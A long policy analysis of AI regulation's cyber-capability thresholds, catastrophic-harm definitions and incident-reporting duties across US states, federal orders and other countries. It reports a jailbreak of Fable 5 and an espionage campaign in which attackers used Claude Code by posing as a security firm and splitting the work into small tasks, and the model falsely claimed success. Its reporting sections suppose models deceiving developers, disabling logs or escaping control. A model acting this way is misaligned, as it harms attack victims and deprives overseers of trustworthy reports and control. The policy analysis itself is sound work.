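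Company A could also raise its threshold to 6. SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and allows material changes at any time, provided the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Company A could therefore release the model and explain the change up to 30 days later. Publication has some value because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the versions, but it is a weak restraint on a company that is willing to defend the change in public.

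The statute also limits which cyber capabilities the framework must address. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so a developer could argue that it needs no threshold for a model that only makes human hackers faster. Several companies voluntarily go further, as OpenAI does with its High level. The law does not specify where a threshold must appear, so Anthropic can put its tiers of cyber risk in a compliance document instead of its main policy.

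SB 53 gives outsiders some information for judging whether a model has crossed a developer's threshold. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover the period before release, when a model may already be capable of skilled hacking. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

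SB 53 doesn't require smaller frontier developers to have a framework, but it forbids all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A small company could break the law by publicly claiming its model was safe while concealing a strong result on a hacking test. It probably would not break the law by publishing nothing about cyber risk.

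*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this arrangement as a way to gather evidence while the technology changes quickly. The companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI)'s *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

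SB 53 doesn't task a state agency with running its own cyber tests or approving a company's threshold, and Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem. Without independent tests, the state will find it easier to catch a company that ignores its own published results than one that tests badly. The law still improves on a voluntary policy, because a company that publishes a commitment and then disregards it now faces legal risk.

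New York and Illinois have followed California. The original scope test in New York's RAISE Act included a minimum training cost of $100 million and covered distilled models, which developers train on a larger model's outputs to copy much of its ability cheaply. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording, and Illinois's SB 315 uses the same wording. All three laws rely on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks that developers write, so none sets a common level of hacking skill at which every company must act.

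Removing the provision on distilled models matters for cyber risk because a company might copy a strong hacking model into a much smaller one that falls below the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature recognised the general problem in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

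From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The statute requires it to consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria favour a definition based on compute over one based on capability. The department would therefore find it difficult to recommend a capability-based definition like the one Maldonado wants Congress to commission from the federal testing centre, even if that definition reflected the danger more closely.

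### The federal response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from the general public. By May, the White House, which had set out to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Resilient Cyber reported that Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small testing body, had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Developers supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards so that the centre could see what the models could do.

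The order Trump signed on 2 June was less strict than drug approval. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is the purest capability trigger discussed here, because the order mentions neither compute nor revenue. It is also the only one for which a government body both sets and applies the cyber threshold.

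The order does not require the developer to do anything as a result of that decision. It calls for a voluntary framework through which companies can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. By its own terms, the same section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The designation is therefore not a complete legal trigger as defined above.

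The 30-day period also ends on the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which can be well before public release. Mythos Preview initially went to roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic expanded that to 200 on the day Trump signed the order, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Earlier drafts of the order reportedly allowed 90 days. A month is short for judging a model whose best performance depends on elicitation, although agencies could continue testing after release.

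Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and quotes a critic who objects that the label itself is not voluntary. The critic is right about the label, but the order doesn't require a company to hand over an unreleased model. The NSA would therefore need the developer's cooperation, or some other legal power, to test a model before release, when a warning would be most useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

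The designation does have a use inside the government. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local governments and companies that run critical infrastructure get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Utilities, small banks and hospitals in rural areas are among the intended users. The order uses the same label to flag a security concern and to identify tools for defenders.

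Ten days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a mandatory export-control directive to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

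The directive cited national security but, by Anthropic's account, gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. If that is right, the jailbreak was poor evidence of any danger specific to Fable 5. But this account comes from the company under restriction, and outsiders can't check it because the government didn't publish its reasons.

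If Anthropic's understanding was correct, a jailbreak, which is a failure of a safeguard, prompted the directive. The same jailbreak would have been irrelevant under Biden's order, which disregarded safeguards. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that nearly all new releases would stop if the government applied to everyone the standard that a narrow jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

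By early August officials had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defined a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. It excluded open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a large gap for a cyber rule, because a developer can't withdraw an open model after release or watch how people use it. The exclusion applies regardless of how well a model can hack, and may reflect a wish not to burden open development.

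The threshold is classified, and the order says the government will share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges a good reason for this, because a public benchmark could show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives government auditors no role, so people outside the process can't tell whether the NSA applies the threshold consistently. The government could partly remedy this by publishing the kind of skill the threshold describes while keeping the test tasks secret.

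Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to prepare, since safeguards take months to build. The White House showed the framework to invited companies and did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In September, a source told Axios that the definition of a covered model basically amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one (*Scoop*, 2026). That is workable for the few developers who regularly talk to officials, but much less so for a new company. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

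The licensing label fits the June directive better than it fits the text of the order. A company that knows the government can suspend its product at short notice has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. But a licensing system normally specifies what applicants need to show, and this one doesn't.

The later federal steps added no capability threshold. On 29 September, six technology companies voluntarily signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, prevent them from hacking other systems and submit to outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). These commitments apply without any finding about how capable a model is.

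The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its research and lacked a permanent leader. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A government that wants to decide for itself when a model has crossed a cyber threshold needs people to run the tests, and the NSA's capacity for this is not public.

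### The UK, South Korea and China

The UK has the opposite combination, a well-funded testing body and no binding trigger. The AI Security Institute ran the 32-step cyber range described earlier and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. It needs developers' agreement to test unreleased models because no British statute requires them to submit one. Nor does the law require a developer to delay release or add safeguards if a model scores high. The results can still influence a company's decision, and they give officials an independent check on its claims, which California's agencies lack.

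Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes binding duties on operators of AI systems whose training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a threshold set by decree. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The risk assessment can include cyber risk, but a system below the compute threshold isn't covered even if it has been shown to write exploits.

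China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It lists the use of AI in cyberattacks as a risk, and proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how advanced it is and how widely it operates. Grading by how advanced a system is comes close to a capability criterion, but the framework doesn't set a level of hacking skill. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, so a model used only inside a company could be very good at hacking without triggering an assessment.

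### Capability triggers by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction and rule | Who writes the cyber threshold | Who decides a model has crossed it | What crossing it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | The president, in general terms | Nobody in practice; companies counted compute | Nothing by itself; reporting began at 10^26 operations |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies; the threshold is classified | The Director of the NSA | The developer can offer early access; no compulsory duty |
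| US, export-control directive of June 2026 | No published threshold | The federal government | Anthropic had to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models |
| EU, AI Act | No cyber threshold; the Act defines high-impact capabilities in general | The provider by notification, or the Commission by designation | For high-impact capabilities, the Article 55 duties apply; no confirmed designation on capability alone |
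| EU, Code of Practice | Each signatory, in its risk tiers | The signatory, under the AI Office's supervision | The signatory can proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| California, SB 53 | Each large developer | The developer | The developer must do what its own framework promises |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Each large developer, on California's model | The developer | As in California |
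| UK | Nobody, in law | The AI Security Institute reports results but makes no legal finding | No automatic legal effect |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Nobody; the trigger is compute | Not applicable | Not applicable; risk-management duties begin above the compute threshold |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Nobody; the guidance grades risk in general terms | Not applicable | No binding duty |

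## Rules that define risk by the size of the damage

A developer's framework under SB 53 has to address only cyberattacks that could amount to a "catastrophic risk". The definition has several conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The risk must be "foreseeable and material". AGORA's copy of the act doesn't define either word or set a minimum probability. If a developer puts the chance of its model causing a $2 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is $2 million a year. That is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a regulator could reasonably consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a large loss material. The developer first decides whether the risk is material, and a court might later disagree.

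The risk must also come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, so the model doesn't have to be on sale. Storage covers the risk of someone stealing the weights, and use covers a model that runs only inside the company.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but need not be its only cause. The act excludes risks from information that anyone can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Repeating an exploit from a public website therefore doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source is a rival company's chatbot. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful hacking by an American intelligence agency.

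The harm can be to people or property. The threshold of more than 50 casualties seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough. Cyberattacks usually hurt people indirectly, by disabling something such as a hospital's records or a chemical plant's controls, so somebody has to show that the victims would otherwise have been unharmed.

The billion-dollar threshold applies to "damage to, or loss of, property", whether tangible or intangible. Stolen money should count, and destroyed data and software plausibly should too. A fall in a company's share price does not count. If an attack forces a listed company to spend $300 million replacing wiped machines, and its market value then falls by $5 billion, the loss that counts is $300 million.

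The act doesn't mention lost income. A car factory that stands idle for a month loses sales, but its machines may be undamaged, so on a narrow reading the lost sales are not property damage. On a broader reading, damage to property includes the cost of being unable to use it. The act states that it "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which favours the broader reading but doesn't require it.

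All the damage must arise from "a single incident", which is also undefined. If criminals use a model to rob 200 companies of $6 million each, the total is $1.2 billion, but a developer could count the thefts as 200 separate incidents.

Finally, the model must be doing one of three kinds of thing in that incident:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
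- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The second item covers cyberattacks, but only those conducted without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Any one of the three is enough to exclude an attack. A hacker who chooses the targets and approves every step is plainly supervising, while one who gives a single instruction and then leaves the model alone probably isn't. The rule is less clear for a hacker who checks in twice a day, or for an attack in which the model works alone for hours between approvals. In the latter case, "conduct" could mean the whole attack or only those hours.

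The act also does not specify whose oversight counts. If a developer's own staff are watching a test when the model attacks an outside company, the developer could argue that the attack had human oversight, though poor monitoring might not count as "meaningful" oversight. A model that escaped from a test and wiped a bank's records could also qualify under the third item, evading control, which has no separate condition about human supervision.

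### How help with a cyberattack dropped out of the definition

California's legislators had twice considered broader cyber wording. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an early draft of that 2024 bill, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, defined a "hazardous capability" as the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. One of these harms was at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The draft combined the two kinds of rule, because it was based on what a model could do but used a dollar threshold for the damage.

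The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The new term covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties (the bill gave no number) or at least $500 million of damage. It applied whether the model conducted the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it, so human attackers with AI help were included. The bill also referred to a "series of cyberattacks", which would have made it easier to count the combined damage from a campaign.

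The provision covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. An attack on an ordinary software company might not have qualified, although a separate provision covered crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight.

The definition would also have had more severe consequences than the one in SB 53, because a developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

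He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended that legislators choose thresholds to fit a clearly stated policy goal, and that they draw on evidence from predictions and simulations as well as from past harms. It did not endorse any particular bill.

SB 53 was meant to carry out these recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes the bill as of 8 July. At that point, a catastrophic risk had to involve a separately defined "dangerous capability", and one such capability was to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The next capability on the list, which covered extortion, theft and serious or violent felonies, required the model to act "with limited human intervention", but the cyberattack capability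 did not.

By 5 September legislators had merged "dangerous capability" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They moved cyberattacks into the item on autonomous crime, removed the words "or assist in", and changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same committee's *SB 53* (2025) for its September hearing lists the merger among changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The list doesn't explain the cyber change specifically, so it is unclear whether anyone asked for it or whether it resulted from tidying up the definitions.

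Other edits changed the threshold for harm. The July version counted "damage to rights in money or property", which might have covered some lost income more easily, such as payments due under a contract. It also counted damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have fit the 200 robberies above. The final version narrowed both phrases and excluded lost share value, but it broadened the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

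### New York's two definitions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE Act, defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damages to "rights in money or property". It didn't mention cyberattacks. Hacking could be covered as a crime that a model committed with "no meaningful human intervention". The Senate's earlier draft had said "limited human intervention", so New York tightened this condition much as California did.

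The original act dealt with human attackers in more detail than SB 53 does. Its list of crimes included aiding and abetting, which might have covered a model that helped a hacker of its own accord. Harm inflicted by a person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This would have been laborious to prove, but it gave courts a way to decide when a developer was responsible for someone else's attack.

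The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the 2026 amendment, replaced all of this with California's definition. The new definition names cyberattacks, which the original did not, and drops the test for human attackers. New York can enforce the amended law from January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

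| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | Financial line | An attack that humans direct with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million of damage | Covered if the model gives precise instructions and the target is critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Covered |
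| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Apparently not covered |
| RAISE Act, original | 100 or more | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | Unclear |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | As in SB 53 | Apparently not covered |

Suppose one person asks a model how to release a pathogen, and another asks it for software that will wipe the computers of every hospital in a state. Both follow the model's expert advice and remain in charge throughout. Under the enacted wording, the first case meets the weapons limb, but the second appears to fall outside the cyber limb, even if it destroys $3 billion of property.

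There is a reasonable argument for this difference. Few people have a legitimate need for expert help in releasing a pathogen, but security professionals ask for help with exploits every day. A rule about "assisting" a cyberattack could cover almost any model that writes code. In the July version, though, the billion-dollar threshold would have excluded most trivial cases, because assistance counted only if it could contribute to a disaster.

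### The billion-dollar line and past attacks

The attacks below can show what a billion dollars of property damage from one incident looks like, although people carried out all of them and none is known to have involved a frontier model.

The clearest example is the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea and put the loss at about $1.5 billion. Bybit lost an asset with a market price in a single operation, so nobody needs to separate lost property from lost income. If a model had carried out the theft by itself, the loss would have exceeded the damage threshold.

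NotPetya probably qualifies too, though this is more debatable. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself through company networks around the world and made the machines it reached unusable. Wired reported in 2018 that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million, much of it from lost business.

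NotPetya would reach SB 53's threshold if only about a tenth of the White House's total were property damage. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers, and a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that an exclusion for acts of war did not defeat the claim. This supports the idea that wrecked data and computers can be property losses, although an insurance policy can also cover interrupted business, and its wording doesn't bind a court reading SB 53. There is a strong case that NotPetya was a single incident, because one piece of malware did the damage after one release. The definition does not require the damage to occur in California.

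WannaCry is harder to classify. In May 2017 this self-spreading ransomware, which locks files and demands payment, hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Estimates of the total loss ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to the $4 billion suggested by Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk. The best breakdown covers one victim, England's National Health Service. The Department of Health and Social Care estimated the cost at £92 million (about $120 million), with £19 million in lost output and £73 million in IT support.

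The cost of recovering locked files is a plausible measure of property damage, but the cost of better security bought afterwards is not, because it pays for an improvement. If losses worldwide divided as the hospitals' did, about 79% would be IT costs. A total loss of $4 billion would then easily meet the damage threshold, and a total of $1 billion would not. We have no good reason to expect a car factory's costs to divide as a hospital's do, so this calculation mainly shows how much the result depends on an uncertain total. The attack also led hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. To meet the casualty threshold, somebody would have to trace serious injuries to those delays.

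The losses from the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare are better documented, but it is still unclear whether the attack would meet a damage threshold. The company processes medical claims for much of the United States. Criminals used stolen login details to enter its systems and deploy ransomware. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, made up of roughly $2.2 billion in direct response costs and $0.9 billion in business disruption.

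The business disruption is lost income. The response costs include rebuilding systems, which resembles repairing property, but also extra medical spending after the company suspended some of its usual management of patients' care. Property damage could well exceed $1 billion, but the published figures don't establish that. Hospitals and doctors also waited weeks for payment. Most of that money eventually arrived, so the hardship caused by the delay would add little to the statutory total. The intruders also copied data on about 190 million people, a very serious breach that is hard to price as property.

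The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 could fail to meet the test despite its size. The British carmaker shut down its systems and stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that grades cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), spread over more than 5,000 organisations. It called the attack the most economically damaging cyber event to hit the UK.

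Most of that estimate was lost output at the carmaker and its suppliers. The company reported £196 million (about $260 million) in exceptional costs related to the attack for the quarter. That figure is only a rough guide to property damage, but it is about a quarter of SB 53's threshold. On the narrow reading, the attack would not be a catastrophe even though it closed car factories for more than a month, but it probably would be one if loss of use counts as damage to property.

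These uncertainties matter less for a framework than for a report after an attack. Before any harm, a developer has to ask whether its model creates a foreseeable and material risk of an attack that would qualify, which doesn't require dividing actual losses into property and income. Bybit and NotPetya make it hard to claim that a billion-dollar cyber loss is unforeseeable. At this planning stage, the condition that the model act without meaningful human supervision is likely to exclude more attacks than the dollar figure does.

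### The espionage campaign of November 2025

A case that Anthropic reported in November 2025 came close to meeting that condition. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on companies and governments. The group told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the attacks into small tasks that looked harmless in isolation. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

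Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. It searched networks for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to an active attack or to decide what data to take. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Outsiders can't readily check Anthropic's figures.

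SB 53 was not yet in force at the time of the campaign, but its cyber provision would have been a poor fit. An official who approves the break-in and decides what to steal exercises meaningful supervision on any ordinary reading, even if the model does nine-tenths of the work. The share of the work a person does is also a bad measure of their control, since a general may command an army while doing very little of the fighting.

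The damage would have been an even larger obstacle. Anthropic reported no deaths, injuries or destroyed systems. A spy normally copies a file and leaves the original in place, so the owner still has the data but has lost its secrecy. A trade secret is intangible property, and its owner could argue that the theft destroyed much of its value. That argument is strongest if the thief publishes the secret. If a foreign agency quietly passes a chemical process to a factory in its own country, the victim may take years to notice the new competitor, and will then have to separate the effect of the theft from other changes in the market.

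The most visible sign of such a loss might be a fall in the victim's share price, which the act doesn't count. And if 30 organisations each lost valuable secrets, the developer could again argue that there were 30 separate incidents.

Government secrets fit the definition even less well. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, including many who had applied for security clearances. A foreign intelligence service could use details in those records to identify or blackmail officials for decades. Yet the records had no market price, and replacing them would have cost almost nothing because the government still had its copies.

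### The case for a high line

A low threshold would also have drawbacks. Criminals already use AI for routine fraud and hacking, and other laws punish computer crime or require companies to disclose data breaches. If "catastrophic" included a $5 million ransomware attack, frameworks would have to cover many ordinary crimes, and regulators could find it harder to identify the models that might shut down hospitals across a country. SB 53's findings call for "targeted interventions" and for avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Bommasani and colleagues advise matching a threshold to its goal, which also favours a high figure if the goal is to prevent disasters rather than to reduce cybercrime in general.

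A billion dollars is also far less than the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". A precaution against a very large attack will often stop smaller ones too. For example, if a developer lets only vetted customers use a model's strongest hacking capabilities, to prevent another attack like NotPetya, a criminal who wants to rob one company can't use them either.

The high damage threshold may also have helped SB 53 become law after SB 1047 had failed to. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final votes, reproduces a letter in which Anthropic supported the bill. The company wrote that SB 53 would formalise what leading developers already did, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. But legislators also dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum penalty, so nobody can tell how much difference the definition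 made.

The case for a damage threshold is weaker when the duty is light. Arnold and Llerena call the harm requirement an "exceptionally high bar" for a basic report that costs a company little to file. They would use broader categories for light reporting and keep narrow ones for more demanding disclosures. SB 53 instead uses one definition for its planning duties and part of its reporting duty.

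Lowering the damage threshold alone would do little to address cyber risk. At $100 million, the costs Jaguar Land Rover reported might meet the threshold, but the cyber limb would still exclude attacks directed by people. Restoring the words "or assist in" from the July version would cover human-directed attacks, but only those that could destroy a billion dollars of property. Neither change would clearly cover the 2025 espionage campaign, because its main harm was the loss of secrets.

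## Reporting duties that start when an incident happens

After an incident, a developer may have to compare the actual loss with SB 53's catastrophe threshold to decide whether it must file a report. Other laws require a report after much smaller losses, or before any loss occurs.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) provides a scale for comparing these duties. It starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in a system not yet exposed to the outside world. Exposure creates a "situation" in which an incident can occur, and the incident is either a near miss or a "harm event". California's list of reportable incidents consists mostly of harm events, and the EU's ordinary cybersecurity law also covers near misses.

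### The four incidents in the state laws

California, New York and Illinois list the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". The kind that requires the most damage is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", in the wording of AGORA's copy of SB 53. On the most natural reading, the harm itself must include more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

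That reading excludes some very large attacks. For example, a model acting alone might attack a payment network and destroy $300 million of property before engineers stop it, when it could easily have destroyed $2 billion. The developer can say that no catastrophe happened. A regulator could reply that a foreseeable risk had materialized, and that courts must interpret the act liberally. But a risk of losing a billion dollars has not obviously materialized when the loss is $300 million.

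Two other kinds of incident qualify even if only one person is hurt, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. One is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. The other is loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury.

Property damage doesn't count for either of these. If a model escapes its developer's control and restarts a factory machine, and a worker breaks a wrist, the developer must report it. If the same model wipes a bank's records without hurting anyone, the loss triggers a report only if it exceeds $1 billion. Most cyberattacks cost money and injure nobody, so developers don't have to report many serious ones.

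The injury requirement also delays reports of stolen weights. If thieves copy a model in March and use it in November in an attack on a hospital that injures a patient, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in November. The developer's reporting deadline doesn't start until it discovers the connection between the theft and the injury.

The remaining kind, deception, requires no harm, but it has several other conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A model that deceives another company's staff while its own developer monitors everything it does doesn't qualify.

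The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", so a test of whether a model will lie to its supervisors is exempt. Deception during a test of hacking skill could still count, because that test has a different purpose.

Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides a shortcut in a coding exercise has deceived its developer, but this is weak evidence that it could cause a disaster. A model that disabled the developer's logs before trying to enter an outside network would be more worrying. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception meets this standard, and the act doesn't specify how much the risk has to increase.

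### How SB 53's list became narrower

California's legislators had considered a much broader list. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records the version of 8 July 2025, which differed from the final text in three of the four kinds of incident.

| Event | Reportable in the July version | Reportable as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
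| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, though the definition of catastrophic risk changed |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test for deception | Always, if it aims to subvert controls or monitoring | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

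The analysis for the Assembly's final vote, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), summarises the September amendments as limiting some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm". That describes the changes to the first and third rows. Deception still counts as an incident without harm, but legislators added the condition about increased risk.

The July version would have suited cyber incidents better. It would have required a developer to report stolen weights even if the developer did not know who took them, and to report a runaway model that wiped the bank's records, whatever the value of the loss. These were incident triggers, but legislators then added an injury requirement, which made them outcome triggers as well.

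There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording somewhat, but an injury requirement is a poor way to exclude trivial cases because it also excludes the theft of a frontier model by a foreign intelligence service. Read literally, the July wording covered an employee who opened a file of weights the day after his permission expired, and a loss of control that cost someone $20. The state also has to review every report a developer files, and legislative staff estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need a few million dollars a year for its new work.

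The narrower list also doesn't fit well with the act's findings, which describe timely reporting as a way to keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and help the government respond when dangerous capabilities appear. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals of incident reporting: learning how to prevent future harm, and holding somebody responsible for past harm. The findings mostly describe the first goal, but three of the four definitions apply only after an injury or a catastrophe, which suits the second goal better.

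Developers can still volunteer information about events outside the list. A theft that hurts nobody might also affect the summaries of internal risk that large developers regularly send the state, but those summaries don't have to describe individual incidents.

### When the state deadlines start

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the act doesn't define discovery. If an engineer notices strange log entries on Monday and the company's lawyers conclude on Friday that the entries are evidence of a reportable incident, the 15 days could start on either day.

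New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report an incident. In Illinois, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the period when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If a developer learns such facts from its logs on Monday, the report is due on Thursday, even if its lawyers are still deciding whether the event qualifies. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off a legal conclusion.

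The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same reasonable-belief test, followed by "or" and a second test that starts the 72 hours at a "determination" that an incident has occurred. A company whose lawyers made that determination on Friday could argue that it had until Monday to report. That reading would make the reasonable-belief test almost redundant, and it is safer to follow the earlier deadline, since a company normally has grounds for belief before it reaches a formal decision.

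Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's law in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the 72-hour deadline among the law's marked differences from California's. The reporting duties in New York and Illinois both start on 1 January 2027. New York's reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

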